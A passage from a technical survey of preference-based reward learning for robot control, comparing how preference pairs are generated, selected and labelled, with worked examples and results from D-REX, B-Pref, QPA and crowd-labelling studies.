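The fifth step labels each pair by true reward, so if a run with 40% random actions happens to beat one with 20%, the pair gets the right label, whereas D-REX would give it the wrong one. This recipe also labels pairs of runs at the same noise level, which D-REX treats as equal. If the 324 trajectories are spread evenly over the six levels, 8,586 pairs, or 16% of the total, fall within a single level. The recipe suits controlled experiments because wrong labels can't be the cause of any failure of the reward model, but it can't be used for a task whose true reward nobody can write down.

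### When more noise does not mean worse behaviour

D-REX depends on the assumption that more noise makes behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues support it with a short calculation. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β. Noise leaves the clone's choice in place with probability 1 − ε, and if there are many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best. The chance of the best action at any step is then β(1 − ε), and over T steps

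expected mistakes = T(1 − β(1 − ε)).

With β = 0.6 and T = 1,000, the clone makes 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 when every action is random. The calculation assumes a finite set of actions, exactly one best action in each state, and states that do not depend on earlier choices. None of these assumptions holds for a walking robot. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although one wrong torque that topples the robot does more harm than a hundred that only slow it down. Experiments on Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games give better support, since average return fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

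The assumption fails if the clone is hardly better than chance. With β = 0.05, the expected number of mistakes rises only from 950 to 1,000 across the whole range of noise, so the labels carry little information. The clone can be this weak when the demonstrations are poor or too few to clone.

It also fails when noise improves the policy. In Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one. A clone without noise may never do so, while occasional random actions launch the ball. Brown and colleagues therefore used 2% noise as the lowest level in Atari. Similarly, a random jolt might free a gripper stuck against the edge of a bin.

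Adding more noise may also stop making the behaviour worse. If a robot already falls within a second at 30% noise, it does the same at 60% and 90%, and the order of those two is arbitrary. Discarding pairs with similar noise levels doesn't remove such pairs, because their levels are far apart. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) estimate how performance changes with noise and train the reward on that relationship instead of on the order alone. Their learned rewards had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work.

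Noise takes the robot into states unlike those in the demonstrations, where an initial reward estimate based on the demonstrations is unreliable. Chen and colleagues changed the imitation algorithm to make it more robust to this shift. A follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), replaces random noise with systematic ways of degrading a policy and reports more accurate reward functions.

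### Progress along a demonstration

The methods that use snapshots or noise rank whole runs and label each clip according to the run it came from. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, instead score each clip by how far it advances along an expert's demonstration. Their five tasks use simulated robot arms and range from lifting a cube (Lift) to assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it (Tool Hang). The behaviours are the demonstrations and, for each task, 500 runs of a policy that succeeds about 40% of the time.

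A pretrained vision network turns every camera frame into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes lie close together. For frame t of a run and frame j of a demonstration, the match is

P(t, j) = exp(−λ × distance between the two frames),

which is 1 for identical frames and falls towards 0 as they differ. The constant λ sets how fast it falls. A second quantity, C(t, j), measures how fully the run has gone through the demonstration's first j frames, in order, by time t. It is the larger of two numbers. One is its own value a step earlier. The other is the value for the preceding frame of the demonstration, C(t, j − 1), multiplied by the match P(t, j). This product is high only if the run has already passed the earlier frames and now matches frame j, so skipping a stage keeps the value low. Taking the larger number means that a stage once reached stays reached. If the demonstration has H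 frames, progress at time t is C(t, H − 1) × P(t, H).

A clip's score is its progress at the end minus its progress just before the start. Adding up the progress at every step could rank clips wrongly. For example, a clip of an arm idling at a progress of 0.8 would have a larger sum than one of an arm advancing from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the first gained nothing and the second gained 0.4. To allow for different ways of doing a task, Luu and colleagues compare each clip with 10 to 40 demonstrations and keep the highest score.

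They then discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than a threshold. Raising the threshold made the remaining labels more accurate against the ground truth but left fewer pairs. Choosing the threshold by label accuracy alone would have produced a less successful policy. The trained policy's success rate was highest at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.95 the labels were almost perfect, but the success rate dropped sharply because so little data remained.

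The labels are least trustworthy for tasks in which a robot arm must undo some of its progress, such as putting an object down to get a better grip or taking out a part that is in the way. A clip of such a step makes no progress towards the final frame of the demonstration, so it can rank below a clip of an arm that keeps going but will fail. Luu and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with scenes in which something blocks the camera's view.

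### Head-to-head results

Tien and colleagues compared noise injection with T-REX-style snapshots on Reacher. They judged the two by the true return of the resulting trajectories, and noise did as well as snapshots or better. This justified their choice of noise injection, but it is weak evidence about generators in general because it comes from a single task, on which noise injection led to poor policies. Even with the large dataset, the arm reached the target in 10% of trials, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward, so equal results can mean that both methods fell short.

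In a wider comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested APEC against its baselines on eight continuous-control tasks, some of which give the agent measurements such as joint angles and others camera images. They report that on both kinds of task, APEC's preferences covered a broader range of behaviour than those of the baselines, and its reward models were closer to the true reward and produced better policies. They argue that this is because noise only perturbs a single policy, whereas a policy in training passes through a wide range of behaviours.

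These two results differ, but they don't necessarily conflict. Tien and colleagues added noise to an expert policy, so their data ranged from random behaviour to the best. APEC is designed for suboptimal demonstrations, and a noisy clone of a mediocre demonstrator generally performs no better than the demonstrator. Whether adding noise produces a wide enough range of behaviour may depend mostly on how good the original policy was.

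How much the snapshots from an imitation learning run vary in quality depends on how well the imitation succeeds, which can differ greatly between tasks. The D-REX experiments include GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, as a baseline. On Hopper, GAIL reached a true return of 2,700, more than twice the best demonstration's 1,168. On HalfCheetah it reached 85, less than half the best demonstration's 188. Snapshots from the HalfCheetah run would contain little good behaviour, and the later policies might not be better than the earlier ones. D-REX reached 2,072 on Hopper and 973 on HalfCheetah. Brown and colleagues report the best of three random seeds for every method, so typical results were probably lower. Even within D-REX's best seed on Hopper, the standard deviation was 1,574.

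The cleanest numerical comparison of automatic labels comes from Luu and colleagues, who changed only how clips were scored. They trained policies directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model, so their results compare the labels themselves and not reward models trained on them. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, averaged over three seeds with 50 trials each. Dynamic time warping is an older way of matching two sequences that run at different speeds, and Robometer is the robot reward model by Liang and colleagues.

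| Source of the labels | Lift | Can | Square | Transport | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress gained in the clip | 96.7 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| Progress summed over the clip | 32.0 | 70.7 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| Dynamic time warping | 90.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 30.0 |
| Robometer | 38.7 | 85.3 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 31.3 |

The first two rows use the same runs, demonstrations and measure of progress. Replacing the sum with the difference tripled the success rate on Lift. The policy had succeeded in 44% of Lift trials before this training, so training on the labels from summed progress made it worse. With only three seeds, the small difference between the first and third rows on Square is not meaningful. On Lift, the gaps between the first row and the second and fourth rows are far larger than the variation between seeds.

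Luu and colleagues also tried labels from the benchmark's own reward. On Lift, Can and Square, where that reward gives points throughout the task, progress labels did about as well, except with one of the two policy types on Square. On Transport and Tool Hang, where the true reward is sparse, progress labels did better. A sparse reward gives nearly the same return to most clips from the middle of a task, even if one is much closer to success, so labels from the true reward can be correct but give the learner very little information.

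Another test used GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained robot model, on ten household tasks with five demonstrations and 20 runs each. Training on progress labels raised the model's average success rate from 50.5% to 72.1%. Imitating the demonstrations and the successful runs raised it to 64.8%, even with the advantage of information about which runs had succeeded.

### Behaviour that no generator produced

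Correct labels cannot make up for behaviour missing from the training data, and skilled behaviour is often the first to be missing. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX's reward models on trajectories much better than any in the training data. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the learned returns kept rising with the true ones, and the trained policies surpassed the best demonstration at every level of demonstration quality. On Ant, the relationship was weaker, and when the reward was learned from the worst 40 trajectories, the policy did not match the best of them. In Pong, the demonstrations were all losing games, and the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

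The data can also lack examples of inactivity. In the Atari experiments with D-REX, every run in the original data showed an agent playing. The learned reward then often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen indefinitely to collect it. Brown and colleagues filled this gap by adding four runs per game in which the agent did nothing and ranking them last. That ranking assumes doing nothing is worse than playing, but they point out that inactivity may be the best choice in very risky settings.

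Tien and colleagues give an example from assistive robotics, in which a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. Nearly all the generated runs approach from the front, and in those runs moving the spoon further towards the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement towards the head, so the trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

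Adding more noise would not necessarily have filled such gaps, because random actions tend to cancel out. Fifty one-unit pushes in the same direction add up to 50 units, but if each push is randomly forwards or backwards, they typically add up to about 7. A noisy Reacher arm jitters but seldom builds up speed. The policy that Tien and colleagues trained on their learned reward spun the arm very fast, in states that the preference data did not contain. An optimised policy can keep up unusual behaviour for a thousand steps, which a noisy expert practically never does.

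Tien and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of taking new pairs from the policy itself. They started with their usual data, trained a policy, and drew ten trajectories from it. They paired these with one another and with the stored trajectories, added the labelled pairs to the training data, and updated the reward model and then the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues had found online labels essential, so the remedy evidently works in some settings, but the experiment by Tien and colleagues does not show why it failed in theirs. Training may have led the policy to new errors in the reward model as fast as the new labels corrected old ones.

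Another approach generates the missing pairs without asking for labels. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (2024) adds "virtual preferences", which count any stored behaviour as better than the agent's current behaviour. The method trains the reward model and the policy in turn, so the comparisons keep up with the agent as it changes. These preferences are mostly right while the agent is a beginner, but they become wrong once it surpasses the stored data. An extended version for imperfect data estimates how reliable the virtual preferences are.

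A generator sometimes produces no good behaviour. One of the ten tasks for GR00T was to put two moka pots on a stove, and all 20 runs that Luu and colleagues collected for it failed. The policy succeeded in 3.3% of trials before training on progress labels and 1.3% afterwards, even though the labelling had used five correct demonstrations.

### A common test set

Training a reward model on each generator's pairs and measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same generator doesn't compare the generators fairly, because the test sets differ in difficulty. Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of easy pairs correctly and 65% of close ones. It scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.89 on a test set with 80% easy pairs, but 0.74 on one with 30% easy pairs. A generator that discards close pairs, as D-REX does, produces an easier test set, which raises the score without improving the model.

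Ranking accuracy is less reliable when training and test labels share the same errors. Noise makes movements jerky, so a model that measured only jerkiness might score close to 1.0 on pairs labelled by noise level without having learned the task. It would do badly on snapshots of a learning agent, which can move smoothly in the wrong direction.

The choice of test behaviours can reverse the ranking of two models. Tien and colleagues found that the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training behaviours but further from it on the behaviours of the trained policies.

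A fair test would give every reward model the same pairs with the same labels. It could use one task and four generators, training one reward model on each generator's data, with the same network and the same number of pairs, and then one policy on each reward model. It would then collect 30 fresh trajectories from every generator and 30 from every policy, including some from partway through the policy's training. These 240 trajectories make 28,680 pairs, and every reward model would rank all of them, with the ground-truth return providing the labels.

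Such a test would be much more informative if accuracy were reported for each combination of sources rather than as one overall figure. The eight sources form 36 blocks, of which 8 take both trajectories from the same source (435 pairs each) and 28 combine two sources (900 pairs each). Accuracy by block would show, for instance, whether a model trained on noisy runs can rank noisy runs but not snapshots. It would also help to separate close pairs from wide ones within each block, since some generators produce many more near-ties than others.

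A reward model is more likely to overrate its own policy than the other three, because training has searched for behaviour that this particular model rewards highly, whether or not the behaviour deserves it. Averaging over all the blocks could almost hide this weakness. The results should report accuracy separately for the blocks that contain the model's own policy, because those are the behaviours the model will have to judge in use.

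## Experiments comparing ways to choose the pairs

Even a modest pool of behaviours contains far more pairs than anyone can label. Cutting 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps each into 50-step segments gives 2,000 segments and almost two million possible pairs, while the budget may cover only 1,000 labels. The simplest way to choose pairs is uniform sampling, which picks them at random. Active selection instead scores candidate pairs by how much the reward model is likely to learn from their labels, and requests labels for the highest-scoring ones.

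The method used to choose training pairs can change pairwise accuracy by affecting what the reward model learns. If the same method is used to choose the test pairs, it also affects how hard the test is.

### What each rule computes

Most active rules need a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. They often get it from an ensemble, which is several copies of the model trained on the same labels from different starting weights. The copies make similar predictions where the labels settle which segment is better, but elsewhere their predictions depend on the starting weights and so differ. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) used seven copies. It also tested dropout, a substitute that needs less computation, which runs one network 30 times with random parts of its last layer switched off.

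Let pᵢ be the probability that copy i gives to segment A beating segment B.

- **Disagreement** is the variance of the pᵢ. Shin and colleagues count votes instead. If a share v of the copies favours A, the score is v(1 − v), which is highest, at 0.25, when the vote is evenly split.
- **Entropy** measures how close a prediction is to a coin flip. For a probability p it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. It needs only one model. With an ensemble, p can be the average of the pᵢ.
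- **Expected information gain** is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is high only if each copy is confident and the copies contradict one another.
- **Optimistic selection**, from Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, adds the standard deviation of the pᵢ to their average.

*B-Pref* also includes a coverage rule that doesn't use the model's predictions. It represents each candidate pair as a list of all its states and selects pairs so that no candidate is far from the nearest selected one. Hybrid rules first shortlist uncertain pairs and then choose a varied set from the shortlist.

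Sampling near the current policy restricts the pool to the agent's latest behaviour and picks pairs from it at random, so it needs no score.

### Four pairs and four models

Suppose an ensemble of four copies gives the following predictions for four candidate pairs.

| Pair | Probability that A beats B | Vote score | Variance | Entropy of average | Information gain | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
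| Clear win | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Agreed near-tie | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Slight split | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Sharp conflict | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The sharp conflict is the most useful pair to label, because either answer shows that two of the copies are badly wrong. Variance and information gain both rank it well above the other pairs. Counting votes does not distinguish it from the slight split, in which all four copies score the segments almost equally. Entropy does not distinguish it from the slight split or from the agreed near-tie, where the copies already make the same prediction and a label may add little.

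The optimistic score is 0.95 for both the sharp conflict and the clear win. Nabail and colleagues describe their rule as favouring segments with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, but the formula contains only the probability that A beats B. A pair of poor segments can therefore score highly if one looks much worse than the other. The score also depends on which segment comes first, so swapping A and B in the clear win lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05.

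### Accuracy from a handful of labels

Shin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on pairwise accuracy. They drew pairs from fixed datasets for six tasks: steering a ball through a small and a medium-sized maze, controlling the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, merging traffic (Flow-Merge), and operating kitchen objects with a robot arm (Kitchen). A simulated teacher labelled the pairs by true return, without errors. In the mazes, the reward model started with five random pairs and gained one more per round, so it had only 10 labels after five rounds and 15 after ten. In HalfCheetah, it started with 50 pairs and gained more per round.

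The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs after five and then ten rounds, averaged over three random seeds. Both active rules use the ensemble.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.818, 0.867 | 0.817, 0.916 | 0.770, 0.862 |
| Medium maze | 0.646, 0.686 | 0.650, 0.783 | 0.638, 0.824 |
| Hopper | 0.929, 0.922 | 0.943, 0.966 | 0.952, 0.966 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.814, 0.873 | 0.852, 0.942 | 0.866, 0.944 |
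| Flow-Merge | 0.808, 0.841 | 0.829, 0.881 | 0.825, 0.861 |
| Kitchen | 0.964, 0.978 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.967, 0.984 |

Random pairs raised accuracy on five of the six tasks after round five, by as much as 5.9 points on HalfCheetah, so Shin and colleagues' statement that accuracy "barely improves" with them is too strong. But the average gain was about 3 points with random pairs and 7 points with either active rule. After ten rounds, choosing pairs by disagreement gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random on every task.

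The quality of the uncertainty estimate matters as much as the formula used to choose pairs. With dropout instead of the ensemble, information gain reached only 0.755 in the small maze, 11 points below choosing pairs at random.

### From better accuracy to better policies

The advantage became less reliable when Shin and colleagues trained policies on the reward models. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. With AWR, an algorithm that learns from stored data, choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on five of the six tasks. On Flow-Merge, disagreement scored 89 and random choice scored 110, even though the reward model from disagreement was 4 points more accurate.

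With CQL, another algorithm for stored data, choosing pairs at random led to better policies than choosing them by disagreement in both mazes and on Hopper. The clearest case is the medium maze, where the reward model's accuracy after ten rounds was 0.783 with disagreement and 0.686 with random choice. Policies trained with AWR scored 86 for disagreement and 72 for random choice, but with CQL the scores were 33 and 41. Shin and colleagues suggest that how queries are chosen may interact with the policy-learning algorithm. With only three seeds, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

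Some of these policy tests are also poor measures of the reward. When Shin and colleagues gave every step in the Hopper datasets the same reward, AWR did about as well as with the true reward. With an all-zero reward, AWR imitates the stored behaviour, which may already be good enough. Uninformative rewards lowered AWR's score by at least a quarter on only five of the 17 datasets they tested. Comparing selection rules on the other 12 could make a useless reward model look adequate.

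Results from online experiments are also mixed. *B-Pref* compared six rules on Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, with ten runs per rule. Disagreement and entropy, the two rules that used uncertainty alone, led to the highest true returns. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage. They trained a version of HalfCheetah to satisfy two simulated teachers, one who preferred speed and one who preferred saving energy, and learned a separate reward model for each. Their entropy rule drew ten candidates for every pair it sent for labelling. Over five seeds, it stayed slightly ahead of uniform sampling on both objectives.

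Segment length had a larger effect. With 300 labels per teacher, Adikari and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and one step. Policies trained with the shorter segments learned faster at first but levelled off by about 200,000 training steps, while those trained with 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. They conclude that how much behaviour each query covers matters more than which segments it contains. However, with the number of labels fixed, longer segments also show the teacher more behaviour in total. The 300 pairs contain 30,000 steps with 50-step segments, but only 600 with one-step segments. The comparison is fair if every label takes the same effort, but a person needs longer to watch a longer clip.

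Nabail and colleagues report the largest benefit. Their agent plans its actions with learned models of the world and seeks out situations where those models are uncertain. On ten Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated arm handles objects such as doors and drawers, success during training averaged 76.1% with optimistic selection and 69.3% without it. Success improved on every task, but more than a third of the total gain came from Sweep Into, where success rose from 11% to 36% and results varied widely between runs.

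Optimistic selection also beat disagreement and entropy on the harder tasks that Nabail and colleagues tested. On Door Open, entropy selection averaged a success rate of 0.1%. One possible reason, which the experiment does not test, is that an agent that cannot yet open the door produces mostly failures of similar quality. Entropy selection would then use the labels on near-ties among those failures, while the optimistic rule would favour pairs with a predicted winner.

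### Pairs near the current policy

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that elaborate selection rules often beat random choice only marginally. They argue that this is because an uncertain pair may show behaviour that no longer matters to the agent. In a small experiment, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Both uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling often selected segments from places that the current policy did not visit. Labels for these segments could improve the reward model overall without helping the policy take its next step.

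QPA picks random pairs from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. With the same number of labels, it clearly outperformed PEBBLE and SURF, two established methods that chose pairs by disagreement between reward models, on six locomotion tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. It also needed only one reward model, while the disagreement rule needed three.

QPA also draws half of the policy's training data from recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter ones to train the reward model. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, choosing recent pairs helped by itself, but the full benefit also required changing the policy's training data. QPA both restricts the pool to recent pairs and drops the uncertainty score, so its success does not show that the score is useless for choosing among recent pairs.

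This strategy makes pairwise accuracy harder to interpret. A reward model trained only on recent behaviour could do badly on test pairs from the whole of training and still guide the current policy correctly. Its errors would matter later, once labelling ends and the policy's behaviour changes. In some tasks, including Quadruped, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, then stopped improving after the last labels arrived.

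Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) address the limited range of the labelled data in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They show that a reward model trained on a fixed set of preferences is reliable on trajectories like those in the set, but less reliable on the new ones a policy produces as it explores. Errors on trajectories close to those of the current policy do the most harm, because they push its next update in the wrong direction.

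Proximal Policy Exploration has two parts. One sends the agent into regions near its current policy that the labelled data barely cover. The other chooses queries from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so that the model learns about the new region without losing accuracy in the old one. On continuous-control tasks, the method made better use of labels and of the agent's experience than the methods it was compared with.

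Hu and colleagues found that performance on locomotion tasks fell when they mixed queries, taking 20% or 50% from the whole store of past experience instead of the latest trajectories. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result if the effect depends on where the additional queries come from. Hu and colleagues added mostly behaviour that the policy no longer produced, while Zhu and colleagues add new behaviour close to the policy, which it may produce next.

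Other methods also rely on the pool to supply useful pairs. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies to behave differently from one another and forms random pairs from their recent trajectories. *SENIOR* (2025) rewards the agent for visiting states that are common in the preferred data but rare in its own recent experience.

### Whether active selection is worth the trouble

The case for active selection is strongest when the pool is fixed and labels are very scarce. With only 15 labels in a maze, even one obvious pair wastes a label that could have been informative. Choosing pairs by disagreement improved accuracy on all six tasks that Shin and colleagues tested. As labels accumulate, random pairs should eventually provide the same information, so the advantage should shrink. In online training, the evidence favours getting the right behaviour into the pool first and treating the score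 used to select pairs as a refinement.

Choosing pairs this way would probably help less with human labellers than these experiments suggest. Shin, Hu, Nabail and their colleagues all used simulated teachers that labelled pairs correctly however small the difference in return. Uncertain pairs are often close, and people make more mistakes on close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the better segment only 52% of the time when the returns differ by 0.1. An entropy rule could therefore use many of the human labels on pairs where the answers are nearly random. Disagreement and information gain are less affected by this problem, as the example with four models shows, but they require an ensemble.

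To show that an active rule helps, an experiment must compare it with random choice from the same pool, using the same number of labels and the same segment length. Otherwise the benefit could come from a different pool or longer clips. The need to train several reward models also counts against the rule if a few more random labels would work as well.

### Pair difficulty and the score

Active selection tends to produce harder pairs. *B-Pref* measured this on Quadruped with a simulated teacher that declared a tie whenever two segments had similar returns. Choosing pairs by uncertainty led to more ties than the other rules did, but still produced better policies. Close pairs can therefore be good training data, even though they are hard to rank correctly in a test.

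A simple model of errors shows how strongly difficulty affects accuracy. Suppose the gap in return that a reward model predicts equals the true gap plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The model ranks the pair correctly unless the error reverses the sign of the gap, so

accuracy = Φ(true gap / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Doubling every gap has exactly the same effect on the score as halving the model's errors.

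This comparison uses two reward models, a coarse one with s = 2 and a fine one with s = 1.5, so the fine model's errors are a quarter smaller. One test set contains random pairs, and the other contains pairs selected by an uncertainty rule.

| True gap in return | Coarse model | Fine model | Share of random pairs | Share of selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 30% | 30% |
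| 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 50% | 10% |

On the random pairs, the coarse model has an accuracy of 0.86 and the fine model 0.90. On the selected pairs, the scores are 0.71 and 0.75. If one research group tests the coarse model on random pairs and another tests the fine model on selected pairs, the worse model will appear to be 11 points better, entirely because its test set has larger gaps.

Papers should report accuracy separately for small, medium and large gaps in true return, using the same group boundaries for every model and giving the number of pairs in each group. Dividing the gaps by the standard deviation of returns in the test pool would make them easier to compare across tasks, though not fully comparable, since tasks differ in more than scale. Each group also needs enough pairs to estimate accuracy precisely. With 100 independent pairs and an accuracy of 0.75, the margin of error is about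 8 percentage points, and it is larger if the pairs share trajectories.

When people provide the labels, no true gap is available. If several people judge each pair, the share of labellers who agree can take its place. Low agreement usually means the pair is close, but it can also mean that the labellers want different things.

The test pairs should come from random sampling or a fixed mix of gap sizes, and never from the active selection rule of one of the models under test. An ensemble, for example, is likely to score poorly on the pairs its members disagree about most, even if it is the best model overall.

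## Labels from simulated teachers, people and vision-language models

The labeller determines which clip in a test pair counts as better, so the same reward model can have an accuracy of 0.9 against one labeller and 0.6 against another on identical clips. Researchers in continuous control get labels from programs that read the ground-truth reward, people who watch the clips, and vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text.

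### Simulated teachers

R*(A) is the ground-truth return of segment A. The error-free teacher prefers A if R*(A) > R*(B), prefers B if R*(A) < R*(B), and declares a tie if the two are equal. Metcalf and colleagues describe it as the most widely used labeller in the field. People do not label this way, so *B-Pref* adds five teachers that each differ from the error-free one in a single way.

- The stochastic teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model with an added constant β, so it prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R*(A) − R*(B)))). At β = 0 it flips a coin, and as β grows it approaches the error-free teacher.
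- The myopic teacher compares weighted returns, Σ γ^(H−t) r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and H is the number of steps. With γ below 1, the end of a clip counts more than the beginning.
- The mistaken teacher takes the error-free answer and reverses it with a fixed probability ε.
- The skipping teacher discards the pair if the larger of R*(A) and R*(B) is below a threshold, since neither clip then shows the desired behaviour.
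- The equal teacher declares a tie if |R*(A) − R*(B)| is below a threshold.

Suppose clips A and B each last four steps. The rewards in A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so its return is 2.2. The rewards in B are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so its return is 1.8. The last column gives the expected score on this pair for a reward model identical to the true reward.

| Teacher | Calculation | Label | Score of a perfect model |
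|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 2.2 > 1.8 | A | 1 |
| Stochastic, β = 1 | 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.60 | A with probability 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Myopic, γ = 0.5 | 0.66 < 1.10 | B | 0 |
| Mistaken, ε = 0.1 | reverses A one time in ten | A with probability 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Skipping, threshold 2.5 | both returns below 2.5 | none | not counted |
| Equal, threshold 0.5 | gap of 0.4 | tie | not counted |

If the stochastic or mistaken teacher is asked about a pair many times, the majority answer is right, but the myopic teacher answers B every time. The stochastic teacher errs mostly on close pairs, while the mistaken teacher errs equally often on close and obvious pairs. The skipping and equal teachers never pick the wrong winner, but they change which pairs remain. The equal teacher removes the closest pairs, which makes a test easier.

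A stochastic teacher's noise depends on the scale of the reward as well as on β. In the walker tasks, a step earns at most 1 point, so the total rewards of two 50-step segments can differ by up to 50. At β = 1, the teacher mislabels about one pair in 22,000 when the gap is 10. The setting that gave a 40% error rate in the example therefore makes the teacher almost perfect on many pairs of longer clips.

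B-Pref's simulated teachers are still in use. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) simulated groups of 12 and 100 users who wanted HalfCheetah or Hopper to move at different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. The users labelled pairs without errors in some experiments and with B-Pref's noise in others. Kim and Choi trained each user's reward model until it agreed with error-free labels on at least 90% of held-out pairs. Some of these users prefer a fast clip to a slow one and others prefer the reverse, so the correct labels differ from user to user. This check can't be run for real users, because nobody has error-free labels for them.

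### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf and colleagues tested how well the error-free teacher stands in for people on the three walker tasks. In each of the ten labelling rounds, they had 50 people judge each of 200 pairs. The majority answer became the label, and they trained the reward model on 100 of the pairs that most people could judge. A total of 2,033 people from 46 countries took part. Other policies learned from the error-free teacher's labels or directly from the ground-truth reward.

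The table shows each policy's true return divided by the true return of the policy trained on the ground-truth reward at the same point in training. The figures are averages over the stated steps and ten random seeds.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
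| 190,000 to 500,000 | simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| whole run | human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| whole run | simulated | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The two kinds of label led to nearly the same results until the last labels arrived at step 190,000. After that, the policies trained on simulated labels performed better, especially in standing.

The first round allows the cleanest comparison because the crowd and the simulated teacher labelled the same pairs. After 20,000 further training steps, human labels had produced better policies on every task: 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. The crowd's label matched the simulated one on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Running therefore had the lowest agreement between labels but the smallest gap in policy performance. Three tasks are too few to establish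 a trend, but the running result shows that quite different sets of labels can produce policies that perform similarly.

The match rates also understate the agreement between the crowd and the simulated teacher. The crowd declared some ties in this round and the simulated teacher declared none, so every tie counted as a mismatch. For example, if the crowd had called a fifth of the running pairs ties, an overall match rate of 58% would mean a rate of 73% on the pairs where the crowd picked a winner.

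Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain the early advantage of human labels. An untrained walker mostly flails, and the error-free teacher picks a winner even when the difference between two clips is meaningless, while a crowd can say that neither is better. This fits B-Pref's finding that a teacher that declares ties can be more useful than one that never does.

They attribute the later disadvantage to people finding it hard to compare clips once both are close to the target behaviour. The evidence for this is mixed. Agreement among the labellers, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 when people agree no more than chance would produce, 1 when they always agree), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Agreement with the simulated teacher fell in the last two rounds for walking, but rose slightly for standing and running. Labellers increasingly agreed with each other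 on standing, the task where human labels fell furthest behind.

The crowd may have wanted something slightly different from what the formula rewards. The comparison would then favour the simulated teacher, because the same formula produced its labels and was used to score the final policies. After the first round, the two sets of labels also covered different behaviour, since each policy generated its own clips. The late gap therefore need not come from labelling errors. One of the policies trained on human labels for walking runs instead, with both feet leaving the ground. The formula does not penalise this because it rewards a raised, upright torso and enough forward speed, however the feet move.

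The majority label can be accurate even when kappa is low. If each of 50 people picks the right one of two clips 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Most studies cannot afford 50 people per pair, so their human labels are much noisier than a 50-person majority.

Metcalf and colleagues found that keeping only the first-round pairs on which people agreed most gave lower scores than choosing pairs at random on two of three tasks. The 100 pairs with the highest agreement led to scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. For running, the high-agreement pairs did better, with 1.08 against 1.01. The pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on all three tasks. People probably agree most on obvious pairs, and a reward model learns little from those.

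### When the formula and the person disagree

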